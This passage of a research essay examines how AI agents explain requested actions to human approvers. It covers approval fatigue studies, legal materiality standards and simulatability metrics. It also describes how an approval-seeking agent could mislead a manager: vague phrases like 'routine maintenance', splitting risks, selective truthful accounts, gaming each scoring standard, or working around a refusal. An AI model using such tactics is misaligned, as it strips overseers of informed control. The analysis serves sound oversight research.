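Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which took them more time and effort. Reorganizing the facts seems to have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen the result is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the organized screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference when a request's danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the organized screen.

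These results probably show explanations at their best. The design takes its facts from a log of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account, and nobody was choosing the explanation to win approval. Half of the requests were also unsafe, so people had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong summary could itself mislead people, but they did not test this.

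### Approval fatigue

Agents make many requests, most of them harmless, and people who approve a long run of them tend to stop paying attention. This is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, it might show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code the script contains.

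Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on the subject. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

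Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, but when the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic had an interest in manual approval performing badly, because in the same post it announces that auto mode will become the default for many customers and promotes the longer unattended work this allows. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain entirely, but the exact figures may not apply to people protecting their own work.

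In a post with the same title, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the shop's orders database.

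Tiredness may explain the decline over a session, but some of the decline may also be sensible learning. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good evidence that the next one will be harmless, even though that inference is wrong for the planted command. The 17% and 5% also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

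The high rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous. People may read plans more closely because there are fewer of them. But a plan also contains more choices that a user might want changed, and rejecting one can simply mean "do it another way". Researchers would need to plant a dangerous step in a plan to test whether people catch more problems in plans.

Asking less often may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in one group wrote their own rules about when an agent should ask them. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than people with other designs did, but approved a larger share of those they saw. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the agent carried out in this group. Perhaps they took a prompt that followed their own rules as a sign that the system was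 working.

All this makes approvals poor evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues note that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company with a 97% approval rate could be wrong to conclude that its explanations are good, or that the agent needs less supervision, because reviewers may be approving out of boredom.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends a version of the usual compromise, in which people make decisions at set points that depend largely on the risk. The shop's manager would then get fewer prompts, but each remaining decision and the explanation that comes with it would matter more.

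### Whether oversight wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing, and enough skill to recognize a bad step. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. When an agent does it instead, they get less practice, know less about the details and start judging plans by whether they read well. This leaves them least prepared for the rare failure that the approval step exists to catch. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, writing about industrial control.

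Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem can reinforce itself. If a developer treats a tired person's approvals as a sign of good work, later versions of the agent may produce more of whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The proposed changes cover both the software and the job. Approvers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could rotate staff, require breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make sure approvers don't benefit from an action going ahead. Someone could also plant known errors to see whether approvers catch them. Several of these measures work even when the approver's judgement has already worsened.

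Mitchell and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent needs them to authorize actions while a long plan is already under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but argue that reading an explanation takes the same attention that long use of agents wears down, and that no screen design can make up for a session that has gone on too long.

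The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some support to the case for better tools, because better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half. But its sessions were about 20 minutes long, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through a month of mostly harmless requests.

The claim about lasting harm has weaker support than the claim about fatigue. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from self-reports, older kinds of automation and tasks such as essay writing. The decline Anthropic measured happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. To show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, researchers would have to follow approvers for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

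### Persuasion, the presence of a reason, and fatigue

An approver might wrongly approve an action because the content of the explanation persuaded them, because having an explanation at all reassured them, or because they had stopped paying attention. Rules about what an agent may say could reduce persuasion, but they wouldn't help if the approver isn't reading the explanations.

The idea that any reason will do comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the favour was small, people agreed about as often to an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", as to a real one, and more often than to a request with no reason. When the favour was large, the empty reason no longer helped. If approvers behave the same way, an empty explanation should be most effective for requests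 that look minor, such as a database change described as "routine maintenance".

An experiment needs three groups to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. One group sees a real explanation, one sees an empty explanation, and one sees none. None of the recent experiments has all three. Kim and colleagues compared explanations with no explanation, so either content or presence could have caused the extra agreement with wrong answers. Warren and colleagues gave their control group a restatement of the verdict, which is close to an empty explanation, and found that real explanations did not increase reliance. That suggests content mattered little when the evidence was at hand. But every group saw some text where an explanation would go, so the experiment can't show what effect its mere presence had.

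The content of an explanation clearly matters to some extent. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when their reasons did not logically support the verdict. Participants saw an explanation in either case, so its presence alone cannot account for the difference. The self-contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment also suggest that content matters, although there were only three and the researchers did not control which explanations contradicted themselves.

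Of these experiments, only Anthropic's provides much evidence about fatigue, because it compared people at different points in long sessions. Tiredness could explain at most the 12-point decline from 17% to 5%. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on, before they had much time to tire. They may have picked up the habit of clicking yes in earlier work, or assumed that nothing in a test could hurt them. Persuasion is an unlikely cause, since the prompts displayed commands and the experiment changed nothing else.

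People can also wrongly approve an action because they are poorly informed, even when they are neither persuaded nor tired. With the short description, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 55% of unsafe requests within a dozen decisions, and facts alone lowered that to 32.5%. Anthropic's testers could see the relevant fact, at least if they could read the command, but mostly approved it anyway. So providing facts may help careful managers a lot but hardly help people who approve requests out of habit.

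Very few experiments vary whether an explanation was optimized for approval. Danry and colleagues told a model to justify wrong verdicts, then selected its explanations for quality, not for how many people they convinced. Herdagdelen and colleagues, and the researchers who tested physicians, varied which option the AI argued for. To measure the effect of optimizing for approval, researchers would have to keep the action and the facts the same and compare an explanation chosen to inform people with one chosen to get a yes. The closest result is the 7.9-point difference between the log and the organized screen, which showed the same facts arranged to make danger easier to see. The designers did not try an arrangement that makes a yes more likely, so the gap between 95% and 60% in the shop's table remains a guess.

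## Standards for an explanation that leave approval out

To compare explanations chosen to inform people with explanations chosen to win approval, researchers first have to decide what counts as informing people. A developer who stops rewarding the shop's agent for approvals has the same problem, because the agent still needs a way to choose an explanation. Both need an approval-independent standard, which is a rule for judging explanations that gives no credit for approval. An explanation could be judged by whether it contains the facts that matter, or by whether the approver then understands the action, decides better, or decides as they would have with all the facts and enough time.

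### Material facts

Under a materiality standard, the agent must include every fact that a reasonable approver would consider important to the decision, whether or not the fact favours the action. Courts have long applied similar rules to people who need someone's consent and also control much of what that person hears.

Company managers are in this position when they ask shareholders to approve a deal. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the sale of one company, TSC, to another, National. TSC's shareholders had approved the sale after the two companies recommended it in a joint statement. One shareholder sued over what the statement left out. The statement cited an investment bank's opinion that the terms were fair and included a substantial premium. It didn't mention a later letter in which the bank valued some of the securities on offer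 at $3.50 each, when their market price was $5.25. A lower court calculated that using the $3.50 figure cut the premium on an ordinary share from 22% to 2%.

The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought such a low threshold could lead managers to bury shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information", so it required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". The shareholder need not prove that the fact would have changed the vote, but the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information. For example, the statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but the Court would not call this omission clearly material because the statement did say that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated half its directors. The Court left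 the dispute about the premium to a trial, because the test depends on what reasonable shareholders would infer.

Medical law uses a similar test. In *Canterbury v Spence*, a 1972 US appeals court case, a surgeon had operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning any risk, according to the patient. The surgeon testified that about 1% of such operations can be expected to cause paralysis. The court thought it unrealistic to make doctors describe every risk, but refused to let the profession's customs decide what patients hear. The court said patients need to know a treatment's dangers, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment, though doctors can skip dangers everyone knows.

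In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a diabetic woman whose doctor had not told her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. It cited an Australian case in which the patient was already blind in one eye, which made a risk to the other eye matter far more than usual. By the same reasoning, an AI should tell a manager who lost orders last spring about even a small risk of losing orders again.

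Both supreme courts have refused to set a numerical threshold. The UK court said a risk's importance also depends on its effect on the patient's life, the benefits of the treatment and the alternatives. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, a law firm's note on a 2011 case, the US court declined to make statistical significance the test for whether a drug company must disclose reports of harm. A developer therefore can't simply program the agent to report every risk above 1%.

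The UK court added that doctors do not meet their duty by bombarding a patient with technical information, which rules out the twelve pages. It also rejected the idea that doctors may wait for the patient to ask. Patients who know the least have the greatest need to hear about a specific risk and are the least able to ask about it. The same is true of a manager who doesn't know that some database changes become irreversible.

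The closest legal parallel to the approval step is a hearing with only one side present. Normally a lawyer may present just the client's case, because an opponent will present the other. But when a lawyer asks for an urgent order without the other side there, nobody supplies the missing facts, so the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts the lawyer knows, including the unfavourable ones. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, which uses the same wording, explains that the hearing should still produce a just result without an opposing advocate. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* describes the judge as wholly dependent on that lawyer for the facts. The shop's manager depends on the agent in much the same way.

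These duties allow the person explaining to take a side. The lawyer can still ask for the order, and the UK court expects doctors to explain which treatment they prefer and why, once the patient knows the considerations on each side. An agent could likewise recommend its change as long as it also gives the facts against making it.

One way to apply the standard is to require the agent to fill in a fixed form for every request. The example here, including the entry under "Doubts", is invented.

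| Heading | Entry for the database change |
|---|---|
| Effects | Checkout becomes permanently faster |
| Risks | 1 in 20 chance of destroying a day's orders |
| Reversibility | Reversible for one hour, then permanent |
| Alternatives | Copy the day's orders first, or leave the checkout as it is |
| Doubts | The agent has not tested the change on a full-sized copy |

Because the form always has a line for reversibility, a manager can see when the agent has left it blank. The "Alternatives" line prompts the agent to mention the safer version of the change, which it otherwise has little reason to do. The agent also can't order the facts to suit the request. Listing effects before risks may still make managers more likely to approve, but it does so equally for good and bad proposals, and the shop can change the order if it finds this harmful.

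If the standard doesn't specify a form, "routine maintenance" fails it because it leaves out the risk and the one-hour limit. The twelve pages also fail, at least if the explanation has to be comprehensible. But the explanation that opens with the speed and the one that opens with the risk both pass, because they contain the same facts. The standard therefore allows either wording, although the choice between them changes the approval rate by 35 points in the invented figures.

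A form also takes longer to read. At the typical speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a manager would need 11 minutes to review 40 requests with short descriptions, and 26 minutes if they came with the user's instructions and a full log. If most of the forms describe harmless changes, approval fatigue may set in well before the manager reaches the dangerous one.

The worst failure is that the agent decides what there is to disclose. Model Rule 3.3(d) covers only facts the lawyer knows, so an agent that never looks for risks can truthfully leave that line empty. It can also list one risk as several smaller ones. A 1 in 20 chance of losing the orders might come from five faults, each with a chance of about 1 in 100, and none may look important alone. The court in *Canterbury v Spence* anticipated this by asking whether a patient would attach significance to a "cluster of risks", but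 someone still has to notice that the risks belong together.

### Understanding

Another approach is to test the approver. After reading the explanation, the manager answers questions about the action's consequences, such as whether the shop could undo the change tomorrow morning. The agent must not see the questions in advance. If *A*₀ is the share of questions the manager gets right without the explanation, and *A*₁ the share with it, the explanation's score is

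(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

A score of 1 means that the explanation removed every mistake, and a negative score means that it misled the manager. Suppose managers get 40% of the questions right before reading anything. With invented results for the four explanations, the scores are:

| Explanation | Right answers after reading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the faster checkout | 70% | 0.50 |
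| "Routine maintenance" | 30% | −0.17 |
| Twelve pages | 55% | 0.25 |
| Opens with the risk | 85% | 0.75 |

Unlike a list of material facts, this test can distinguish the top row from the bottom row. If busy managers stop reading before they reach the risk, they will get the questions about it wrong. Real managers might do better or worse than these figures, but the shop could find out how well they do without deciding whether the change is a good idea.

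The formula comes from related research on whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly wouldn't be hard to find.

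Chen and colleagues measured an explanation's precision, meaning the share of predictions drawn from it that turn out right. They also measured its generality, which is higher when it supports predictions about more varied cases. The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about 0.02), so training on human approval might not have improved it. Both models are now old, but a manager who judges a newer model's explanation by how sensible it sounds could still mistake plausibility for precision.

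A precision score doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because people can often guess what a model will do without one. Later studies therefore collect predictions both with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this design, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to both human users and language models acting as judges.

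*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the formula above and used it to test 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models predicted its answer about a slightly different patient. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' mistakes, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

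The shop's manager needs to predict what an action will do, which is harder to check than a prediction of what a model will answer. Researchers can run a model again to see whether a prediction was right, but nobody can run the database change repeatedly on the live shop. If the agent supplies the correct answers, a manager who has learned the agent's mistakes will score perfectly, so someone else has to supply them, perhaps after testing the change on a copy. The predictions can still be fairly loose. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) makes this point about summaries, where an explanation can't reveal the exact wording but can narrow down the possibilities. Similarly, the manager needs to predict that the shop could lose a day's worth of orders, but not the exact number.

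An explanation can include the relevant facts and still not help people predict what will happen. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a predictor model the output of three tools that read another model's internal activity. None of the tools helped the predictor judge whether a change to the prompt would change the other model's behaviour. Their output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output included such a statement in 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. Similarly, an agent could tell a manager that its change rewrites the orders table and that the system deletes its recovery files every hour, without saying that the change will therefore become permanent.

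Testing managers takes time, so a developer would probably want a language model to take the test in their place. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with this. In its experiments, one model had to predict how another would classify pieces of text. The predictor often seemed to ignore the explanation and classify the text on its own, and on several datasets it scored above 70% without seeing any explanation. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" prevented this shortcut but created another, because an "explanation" that only revealed which label stood for which category beat every real explanation method.

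A language model that stands in for the shop's manager would have similar weaknesses. It would have learned in training that database changes can destroy data, so it might pass the test after reading "routine maintenance", when the real manager would fail. An agent that can predict the questions may also explain little beyond the answers. That does no harm if the questions cover everything important, but nobody can be sure they do.

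The standard also gives the agent a reason to produce a particular state of mind in the manager, which was Armstrong's objection to rewarding understanding. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes accepts this drawback as necessary for a useful explainer. He wants an AI to act like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them, although he admits that beliefs and desires are entangled.

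The worst failure of this standard is that better understanding can lead to a worse decision. One commenter on Armstrong's argument showed this with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers that pay different amounts on average. A gambler believes that lever 1 pays 1 per pull and lever 2 pays 2, but the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. The gambler overestimates both levers and still correctly chooses lever 2. Someone then shows the gambler a long and honest record of lever 2's payouts. The gambler learns that lever 2 pays 2/3, still believes that lever 1 pays 1, and switches to lever 1, which pays less.

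| | Belief about lever 1 | Belief about lever 2 | Choice | Real payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the record | 1 | 2 | Lever 2 | 2/3 |
| After the record | 1 | 2/3 | Lever 1 | 1/2 |

The combined error in the gambler's two beliefs falls from 1.83 to 0.5, but the gambler's payout per pull also falls by 1/6, which is a quarter of the original payout. The commenter thought doing this on purpose should count as manipulation.

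An agent that seeks approval could use the same method. Suppose lever 1 is its database change and lever 2 is leaving the checkout alone. The agent gives a long, truthful account of how many customers the slow checkout drives away, but says nothing about the change, which the manager overrates. The manager can then answer more questions correctly than before, but approves the worse option. The test would catch this if it gave enough weight to questions about the change. It would also catch this if it included a question about which option is better, but that question is already about the decision.

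### Decision value

If the aim is a good decision, the developer could score that directly. The decision value of an explanation is the improvement it makes to the outcome the approver can expect:

value of *e* = expected outcome of deciding after *e* − expected outcome of deciding without *e*.

The developer has to measure the outcome by what matters to the approver. For the gambler, the honest record has a value of 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, so it fails this standard. The developer can also subtract an amount for the time and effort of reading, which lowers the value of the twelve pages and of the long manuals that Emmons and colleagues found less useful than a short summary.

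For the database change, the verdict depends on how much the faster checkout is worth. Set the value of a day's orders at 100, so that a 1 in 20 chance of losing them costs 5 on average. If the faster checkout is worth 8, the change gains 3 overall. If the checkout is worth only 3, the change loses 2. Suppose that managers refuse the change when they get no explanation, and ignore the time they spend reading. Multiplying the gain or loss by the approval rates gives:

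| Explanation | Value if faster checkout is worth 8 | Value if faster checkout is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the faster checkout | 2.85 | −1.90 |
| "Routine maintenance" | 2.70 | −1.80 |
| Twelve pages | 2.55 | −1.70 |
| Opens with the risk | 1.80 | −1.20 |

Under this standard, the explanations rank in the same order as their approval rates if the change is worth making, and in the reverse order if it isn't. When the change is worth making, "Routine maintenance" ranks second even though it tells the manager almost nothing.

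The worst failure of decision value is that, although it gives no credit for approval as such, in practice it can reward the same explanations that an approval-seeking agent would choose. The formula for an agent that wants its change approved was W + P(yes | *e*) × (V − W). Decision value has the same form, except that V and W now measure what is good for the manager. Whenever the agent thinks the change is good for the manager, as a well-meaning agent nearly always will, it gets the best score by maximizing the chance of a yes.

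The doctor in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* reasoned similarly. She testified that she didn't tell diabetic patients about the risk because most would then have asked for a caesarean section, which she believed was against their interests. By her estimate, silence had the higher decision value. The court held that doctors may withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but not to prevent a choice they consider unwise. The court in *Canterbury v Spence* had also held that doctors may not stay silent just because the truth might put a patient off treatment. An agent that chooses its words to prevent a foolish refusal is doing what both courts said doctors may not do.

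The developer could avoid some of this by measuring decision value from what the manager believes before hearing the answer, averaging over the possible answers. A person who reasons correctly never expects to lose by getting free information. Suppose the gambler's uncertainty about each lever has a standard deviation of 1. Learning the true average of lever 2 then looks worth about 0.08 per pull, because that average might be below 1. With the real averages, learning it lowers the average payoff by 0.17, but nobody could tell that from the gambler's beliefs.

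This version measures how useful it is to answer a question, whatever the answer is, so the agent can't improve its score by steering the manager towards a particular decision. It is better suited to designing the form than to judging a finished explanation. For example, to decide whether the form needs a line about reversibility, the shop could estimate how often knowing whether an action can be undone would change a manager's decision, and how much would be at stake.

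But both versions need the manager's values. The manager may never have considered how much extra speed would justify losing a day of orders, and an agent that estimates this for the manager can choose a figure that favours its proposal. If the shop could write down all the relevant values in advance, it might not need a manager to approve the changes.

### The informed approver

The remaining candidate leaves the values with the manager. It prefers the explanation that brings the manager's decision closest to the one they would make with all the facts and enough time. As a formula, the agent would maximize

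P(decision after *e* = informed decision).

Comparing overall approval rates isn't enough, because two groups can have the same rate while different people say yes. Suppose 80 of 100 managers would approve the database change after studying everything. The twelve pages get 85 approvals, the closest total to 80. But if managers approve the twelve pages out of exhaustion, regardless of what they would have decided after studying everything, only 68 of those approvals come from managers who would have approved anyway. Another 3 managers refuse and would have refused, so 71 decisions match. Opening with the risk gets 60 approvals. If all of them come from managers who would have approved, those 60 decisions match, as do the refusals of the 20 managers who would have refused, for a total of 80.

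The next table shows the same calculation for other informed approval rates. For simplicity, it assumes that the top three explanations get approvals regardless of what managers would have decided, while approvals for the one that opens with the risk come first from managers who would have agreed anyway.

| Explanation | Matching decisions if 50 informed managers would approve | If 80 would | If 90 would |
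|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the faster checkout | 50 | 77 | 86 |
| "Routine maintenance" | 50 | 74 | 82 |
| Twelve pages | 50 | 71 | 78 |
| Opens with the risk | 90 | 80 | 70 |

So the verdict depends on the agent's estimate of how many informed managers would approve, which the manager never sees. Once that estimate exceeds about 82%, the agent does best to open with the speed again. This is the standard's worst failure, because an agent can justify almost any persuasion by predicting that the manager would have agreed in the end.

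Courts have also found this kind of estimate difficult. To win damages, a patient has to show that they would have refused the treatment if they had known the risk. The court in *Canterbury v Spence* thought a patient's own answer at trial was hardly more than a guess and might be influenced by the injury. It preferred to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. The UK court did reach a conclusion about Mrs Montgomery herself, partly because her own doctor had testified that she would have asked for a caesarean. The U.S. Supreme Court avoided the question in *TSC Industries*. It said nobody could be certain how shareholders would have voted, and it resolved doubts in their favour, in part because management controlled the statement's contents.

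The shop has the same reason not to let the agent make the estimate. It could instead give other managers a sample of old requests, all the records and a free afternoon, and see what they decide. This would be expensive, and those managers might care about different things from the one who must approve the next change. But the estimate wouldn't come from the agent's own view of its proposal.

It is also unclear whether reflection leads to one result. Byrnes asks whether a person given infinite time would go mad, and how many people's beliefs would end up true even after ideal reflection. An afternoon of reflection is less of a problem, but the order in which managers read the records might still affect their answers. The shop could test this by showing half of them the benefits first and the other half the risks first. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other approve, the agent has no single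 informed decision to aim at. Managers will probably agree more about a database than about a change that replaces some of their staff, where more of the disagreement is about values.

Byrnes also wonders whether an AI that pursued people's idealized conclusions would still be corrigible. If the AI was sure that the informed manager would approve, it might treat the real manager's refusal as a mistake to work around. The shop can reduce this danger by using the standard only to judge explanations, so that the real manager's refusal still stops the change.

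### What the AI has to know

| Standard | What the AI has to know | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Material facts | The facts, and what people in the approver's position care about | Avoid looking for risks, or split them up |
| Understanding | The consequences, and what the approver already believes | Guess the questions, or inform the approver about only one option |
| Decision value | The consequences, how the approver will react, and what they value | Overrate the proposal's benefits |
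| Informed approver | The consequences, how the approver will react, and what they would decide after reflection | Predict that they would agree |

The bottom two standards in the table come closer to what the shop wants, which is good decisions that its managers would stand by. But they depend on the agent's judgement of whether the manager should approve, so an error in the proposal carries over into the explanation. The top two require the agent to know less about the manager, and an outsider can check them without knowing whether the change is a good idea. An inspector can compare the form with the agent's records, and an examiner can test whether the manager knows about the one-hour limit.

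For individual requests, a fixed form backed by occasional tests of understanding therefore seems the safest choice, although the approver will sometimes reject a good change that a better-worded explanation would have saved. The agent will still have an incentive to win approval, and a developer who trains a model on test scores may get one that raises the scores without improving understanding. The shop can still use the other two standards when it designs the form and the questions. The bandit example suggests that both should cover leaving the checkout alone in as much detail as changing it.

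## Removing the AI's interest in the answer

A form and a test of understanding are both ways to judge what the agent writes. A designer could instead change the agent's goal so that it gains nothing from approval. The agent would then have no motive to manipulate the manager. Armstrong argued that there is no clear line between manipulation and explanation, but that would matter less for such an agent.

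In an online discussion of whether a corrigible AI could still lead people astray, one commenter argued that corrigibility is mainly meant to rule out an AI that optimizes its behaviour to have some effect on a person. On this view, the relevant question is which effects the AI selects its behaviour for, regardless of whether it believes it is helping.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could follow such a rule. Someone who has to keep an infant alive in the wilderness, without optimizing for any other effect on the infant, will still shape the child with almost everything they do. The first commenter replied that "choose whatever gives the child the best chance of survival" is a clear instruction. But an agent can follow a clear instruction and still use influence as a means. Yet another commenter gave the example of an AI that is asked to help someone survive and converts them to a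 religion because a church would give them a support group. Similarly, the shop's agent needs the manager's approval as a step towards finishing its task.

### Leaving the decision out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduces a general method for removing this kind of motive. It uses diagrams in which arrows show what causes what. For the shop, arrows run from the explanation to the manager's decision, from the decision to the database, and from the database to the agent's score. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its score. The manager's decision lies on such a chain.

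The method cuts the chain in the agent's calculations and leaves the real world as it is. The designer picks a default explanation, such as the completed form, and estimates how managers respond to it. The agent then evaluates every explanation as if the manager would respond as they do to the default. If 60% of managers approve after reading the form, the earlier formula for the agent's expected value becomes

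W + 0.6 × (V − W)

whichever explanation it sends. Opening with the faster checkout no longer gains it anything.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can only get past by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in, but an agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in anyway, it takes the short way, even if it knocked them in by accident, as sometimes happened when the agent made one move in ten at random.

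The shop's agent would also be indifferent to an accidental misunderstanding. If the manager approves the change because they wrongly believe the shop can always reverse it, the agent will go ahead. It has no reason to correct the mistake, even though it had no reason to cause it. Christiano's broader sense of "corrigibility" requires more than this. He wants AI systems that help him stay informed, avoid unpleasant surprises and clarify his own preferences.

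Ignoring the manager's decision can also make the agent choose worse proposals. Suppose one plan would gain the shop 10 units but has a 5% chance of approval, while another would gain 6 and has an 80% chance. An agent that assumes a 60% chance for every plan values these at 6 and 3.6, so it proposes the first, which the manager will almost certainly refuse. The designer could instead set a separate default for each plan by estimating how managers would respond to seeing it on the form. The agent would then propose the second plan, but it would again have a reason to favour plans whose dangers don't show up on the form.

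The method also doesn't prevent unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation where users grow more interested in whatever articles a system recommends. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the change without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the part of the world the agent ignores is "stable", meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm there. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

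A busy manager's approval is probably less stable than that. An agent that learned the phrase "routine maintenance" in training might keep using it after it no longer had any stake in getting approval. The shop would also struggle to estimate the default over a long series of requests, because each explanation changes how much the manager trusts the next one, and experiments generally can't isolate effects that build up over several steps.

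### A separate explainer

Another way to remove the motive is to have a different system write the explanation. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky challenged readers to list principles for an AI that does one limited task without wrecking the world. In his reply, Jan Kulveit proposed having an independent "translator" system give human-level explanations. He gave the idea one line, so most of the details are open.

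In the shop, the translator would read the agent's plan and records and fill in the form. The developer could reward the translator for accuracy, or for the understanding score, and never tell it whether the manager approved. The explanation would then come from a system whose reward does not depend on approval, instead of from the agent seeking the change.

But the agent could still choose what the translator has to describe. The harmless-looking file name in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, report.csv, would look just as harmless in an honest translator's summary if the translator didn't know what the file contained. An agent that optimizes for approval could learn to split a risky change into steps that each look reversible. It could also learn to keep notes that a translator will summarize favourably, and a translator that reads only those notes can do little more than change their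 wording.

So the translator needs evidence that the agent can't arrange, such as logs, test results and perhaps the agent's internal activity. Kulveit also lists strong incentives for an AI to consist of separate modules that exchange messages people can interpret, which would give the translator more evidence. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that such a translator may be far off, since the tools they tested often picked up the relevant facts but hardly ever the causal link between them.

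Independence is also easy to lose. If both systems come from the same underlying model, they may overlook the same risks. And if the product team compares several translators and keeps the one whose forms get the most approvals, it is again selecting for approval, even though neither system has a stake in the manager's decision.

### Answers for cases where nobody reads them

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how to remove the motive to manipulate people from an oracle, a simpler kind of AI that can only answer questions. An oracle can still manipulate people through its answers, so the paper's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody sees what it wrote.

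Before each answer reaches a reader, there is a small chance of an "erasure". When one happens, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward, shuts down, and only then can people read the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best average score for an honest estimate. The oracle therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws this as two linked worlds, and as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out, the incentive to influence the real one vanishes because the reward comes only from the other.

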